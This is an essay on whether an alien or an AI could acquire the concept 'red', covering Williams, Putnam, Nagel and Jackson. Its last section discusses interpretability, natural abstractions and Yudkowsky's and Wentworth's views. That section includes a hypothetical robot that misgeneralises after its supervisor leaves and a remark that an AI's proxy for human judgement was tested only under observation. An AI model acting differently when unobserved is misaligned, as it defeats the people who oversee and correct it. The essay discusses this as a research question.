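An alien might learn about red because it has to deal with people. Another commenter on the essay suggests putting both players of the pixel game on one board. The player who scores for the top and bottom halves has no use for "rim" and "middle" when playing alone. But once an opponent keeps flipping squares according to that pattern, the player needs those concepts to predict how the board will change.

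An alien that drove on our roads or sold us fruit would soon have a use for "red", because drivers stop at red lights and shoppers leave green tomatoes on the shelf. It would only need to be interested in something that humans affect, not in human concepts themselves. Red would then be a convergent concept for minds that live among humans, though an alien on a planet that humans had never influenced could do without it.

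On Byrne and Hilbert's account, colours are types of reflectance, so the alien learns something from its calculation about the tomato itself, which would still be true if everybody on Earth went blind. A tempting alternative is that red is a fact about humans, a power that tomatoes have to produce a certain experience in us. Byrne and Hilbert argue in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?* that this view owes any plausibility it has to a mistaken picture of perception. On either view, the alien had to study humans before it could do the calculation.

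### The view that owes least to any viewpoint

The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly separated what is in the world from what comes from the observer, a distinction Hilary Putnam discusses at length in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* (1992). Williams proposed an "absolute conception", a description of the world that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of whoever gives it. Investigators very different from us might arrive at the same description. It would include shape, mass and charge but not green, since aliens with other eyes, or none, might never recognise such a property. Williams accepted that we know grass is green, but he thought we know it from our own local perspective.

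He also thought that the absolute conception could help to explain such perspectives. Putnam illustrates this with Elmer, who stands on a hill and sees Ermintrude as tiny in the valley below, while she sees him as tiny too. A plan of the hill and the laws of optics explain both views, though the plan doesn't describe either person as tiny. Similarly, the alien's tables explain why a person groups the tomato with the toy and not with the lime, without using the words "red" and "green".

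Putnam thinks Williams dismisses colour too quickly. If a red surface looks grey to a colour-blind person, Putnam argues, that doesn't show that the surface has no colour of its own, because the person may simply be mistaken. He cites Jonathan Westphal's proposal that a surface is green if it reflects little red light compared with light of other colours. An alien could measure this physical property but would still need to be told which wavelengths count as red light, so the proposal still depends on how humans classify colours.

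Putnam also asks what "explain" can mean here. Physics might predict that a person will move a tomato to the left and make the sound "red". To explain that the sound describes the tomato, we also need the notion of one thing being about another, which Williams doubted physics could provide. Williams said the absolute conception would help to explain to us how we came to grasp it, but not necessarily to alien investigators. Putnam adds in *Reply to Bernard Williams’ ‘Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline’* (2001) that "converge" is itself a term about meaning. Two species converge only if they come to believe the same thing, so someone has to be able to say what each believes.

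This objection is stronger against Williams's general picture than against the alien's claim to have learned the sorting concept. We can check that claim by comparing how the alien sorts surfaces with how we sort them. This doesn't require a theory of meaning, but deciding whether the alien means what we mean by "red" or is only predicting what we would say does.

Williams accepted that a description of this kind would be little help with many human activities, which need concepts rooted in our own practices and history. An alien that spent long enough with us would probably start asking for "the red cup" instead of specifying its colour with three numbers.

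### What the bat and Mary leave out

The alien still might not know what red looks like. The best-known argument for this kind of gap is Thomas Nagel's "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find insects by listening to the echoes of their own cries, which is unlike any sense we have. Nagel argued that we could know everything about the bat's ears and brain without knowing what this is like for the bat. If I imagine hanging upside down in an attic, I learn only what it would be like for me to behave as a bat does. The eyeless alien, which has sonar, might find it easier to imagine being a bat than being human.

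One reply, which Yetter-Chappell argues for in *Low-Res Consciousness*, is that we can find out a lot about how an alien's experiences are organised, even though no amount of physiology could show us how they feel. Her example from human vision is a lavender water bottle that looks coloured, but not any particular colour, when she sees it from the corner of her eye. This fits the anatomy, because there are far fewer cones away from the centre of the retina and the brain pools their signals more coarsely. She concludes that the experience itself leaves out the exact shade.

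An alien could reach that conclusion by comparing people's reports with their anatomy, and would know something about human colour experience that many humans have never noticed. It couldn't rely on anatomy alone. As Yetter-Chappell notes, each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve attaches, so an alien anatomist might expect us to see a hole there when we close the other eye, but we don't. Nagel allowed that structural features might be easier to describe objectively, but he thought such descriptions would still leave something out.

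In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, namely what it is like to see red. Jackson argued that this is a fact, and so the physical facts she already knew were not all the facts about colour vision.

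The same paper has a less famous character called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes that look alike to everybody else into two groups, and sorts them the same way again after they are mixed up. He says the two groups are quite different colours, and tests show that his eyes respond differently to them. Compared with Fred, we are all in the alien's position. Jackson thinks we could build a device that sorted tomatoes as Fred does and still not know what his extra colour is like.

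Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities when she leaves the room, not knowledge of a further fact. She can now imagine red, remember it and recognise it by looking. This account fits the alien fairly well. It can already recognise red things with its spectrometer, and it may lack only the nervous system to imagine or remember them as we do. Critics answer that Mary also seems to learn which experience other people were having all along, and that this sounds more like learning a fact than gaining a skill. Jackson later gave up his original conclusion, but others still debate it.

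The alien will sort objects into the same piles whoever is right. Nagel and Jackson give us reason to doubt that the alien could share the sensation of colour, but not that it could learn the sorting concept, the similarity structure or the physical quantity.

### Reading the concepts inside an AI

For AI researchers, the practical question is whether they could look inside a system with other inputs and find concepts they understand. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth says the natural abstraction hypothesis gives hope that they could. If many kinds of mind converge on the same abstractions, a neural network should contain representations of them, and researchers with the right mathematics should be able to find them. He and Lorell had the same aim in their post on adjectives, *Interoperable High Level Structures*. They think ambitious attempts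 to interpret AI systems need structures that accurately represent the AI's own concepts and also match human ones. By their account, "red" is less likely than a noun to be such a structure.

Even if an AI sorts surfaces exactly as people do, we can't assume that it contains a single variable for red. Wentworth points out in the interview that a system could perform perfectly while scrambling all its data on the way in and unscrambling its answers on the way out, with apparent noise in between. He still expects training to favour natural abstractions, because it favours solutions that keep working when the data or the network changes a little.

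Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about advanced AI, has described the thoughts of such systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that this view explains most of their disagreement. He thinks that nearly every technical plan for keeping AI safe would fail if human concepts couldn't be translated faithfully into an AI's own terms, or if the translation were too long to use. He gives Yudkowsky a 10% to 20% chance of being basically right.

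Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than the earlier remark. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because such thoughts help predict the natural world. He expects bigger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the biggest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one of his examples, since an AI might have nothing like human effort. He also includes human values and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

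Red doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Reflectance belongs in the same category as electrons, but the border of red depends on human eyes and habits, so in that respect the concept resembles the reflective ones. Even so, red shows that such a concept can be easy to translate, because the human part of it is mostly three curves and a list of names. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that values depend on far more of the person, and an example in Putnam's chapter supports him. Following Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, Putnam describes an outsider who has studied how people use the word "cruel" without imaginatively sharing their concerns. Nobody has a table like the one for colour that would help this outsider, who would correctly call torture cruel but be baffled when people called an apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty.

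An AI could also predict people's use of a concept without reasoning in terms of it. Wentworth and commenters on his post discuss an AI that simulates the world as quantum fields. One commenter asks why it couldn't translate into human terms when needed, as a physicist can still do school mechanics. Wentworth, arguing a case he thinks is probably wrong, replies that it perhaps could but would have no reason to, because it could calculate which sounds from its speaker would have the effects it wanted. Another commenter adds that the danger comes when no person is there to predict, because the AI must then rely on an internal stand-in for human judgement that was tested only when people were present.

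Suppose a company trains a sorting robot on real tomatoes and limes, and an employee marks its answers. The robot has one detector, which measures light at 650 nanometres, and it learns to call a surface red if the surface reflects at least half of that light. It gets every answer right. After the employee leaves, the robot puts the toy tomato with the limes and a sheet of white paper with the tomatoes. A researcher who had examined the robot before then, and found an internal variable that matched "red" on every training example, might have concluded that the robot shared our concept.

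That researcher would do better to test the variable on surfaces that separate red from its likely stand-ins, such as metamers and white paper. She could also look for red in a more capable system's model of people. An AI that identified minerals from hundreds of narrow wavelength bands might never use red to describe a rock, but still represent it to predict what a geologist means by "the red one".

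Even if she found it, Yudkowsky and Wentworth would still share a problem, because a robot may represent red perfectly well without having the goal of picking out the tomatoes we asked for. Yudkowsky suspects that they disagree more about whether builders could reliably direct an AI towards a chosen goal, even when the AI has a concept that fits it. Wentworth answers that he doesn't expect current training methods to manage this either.
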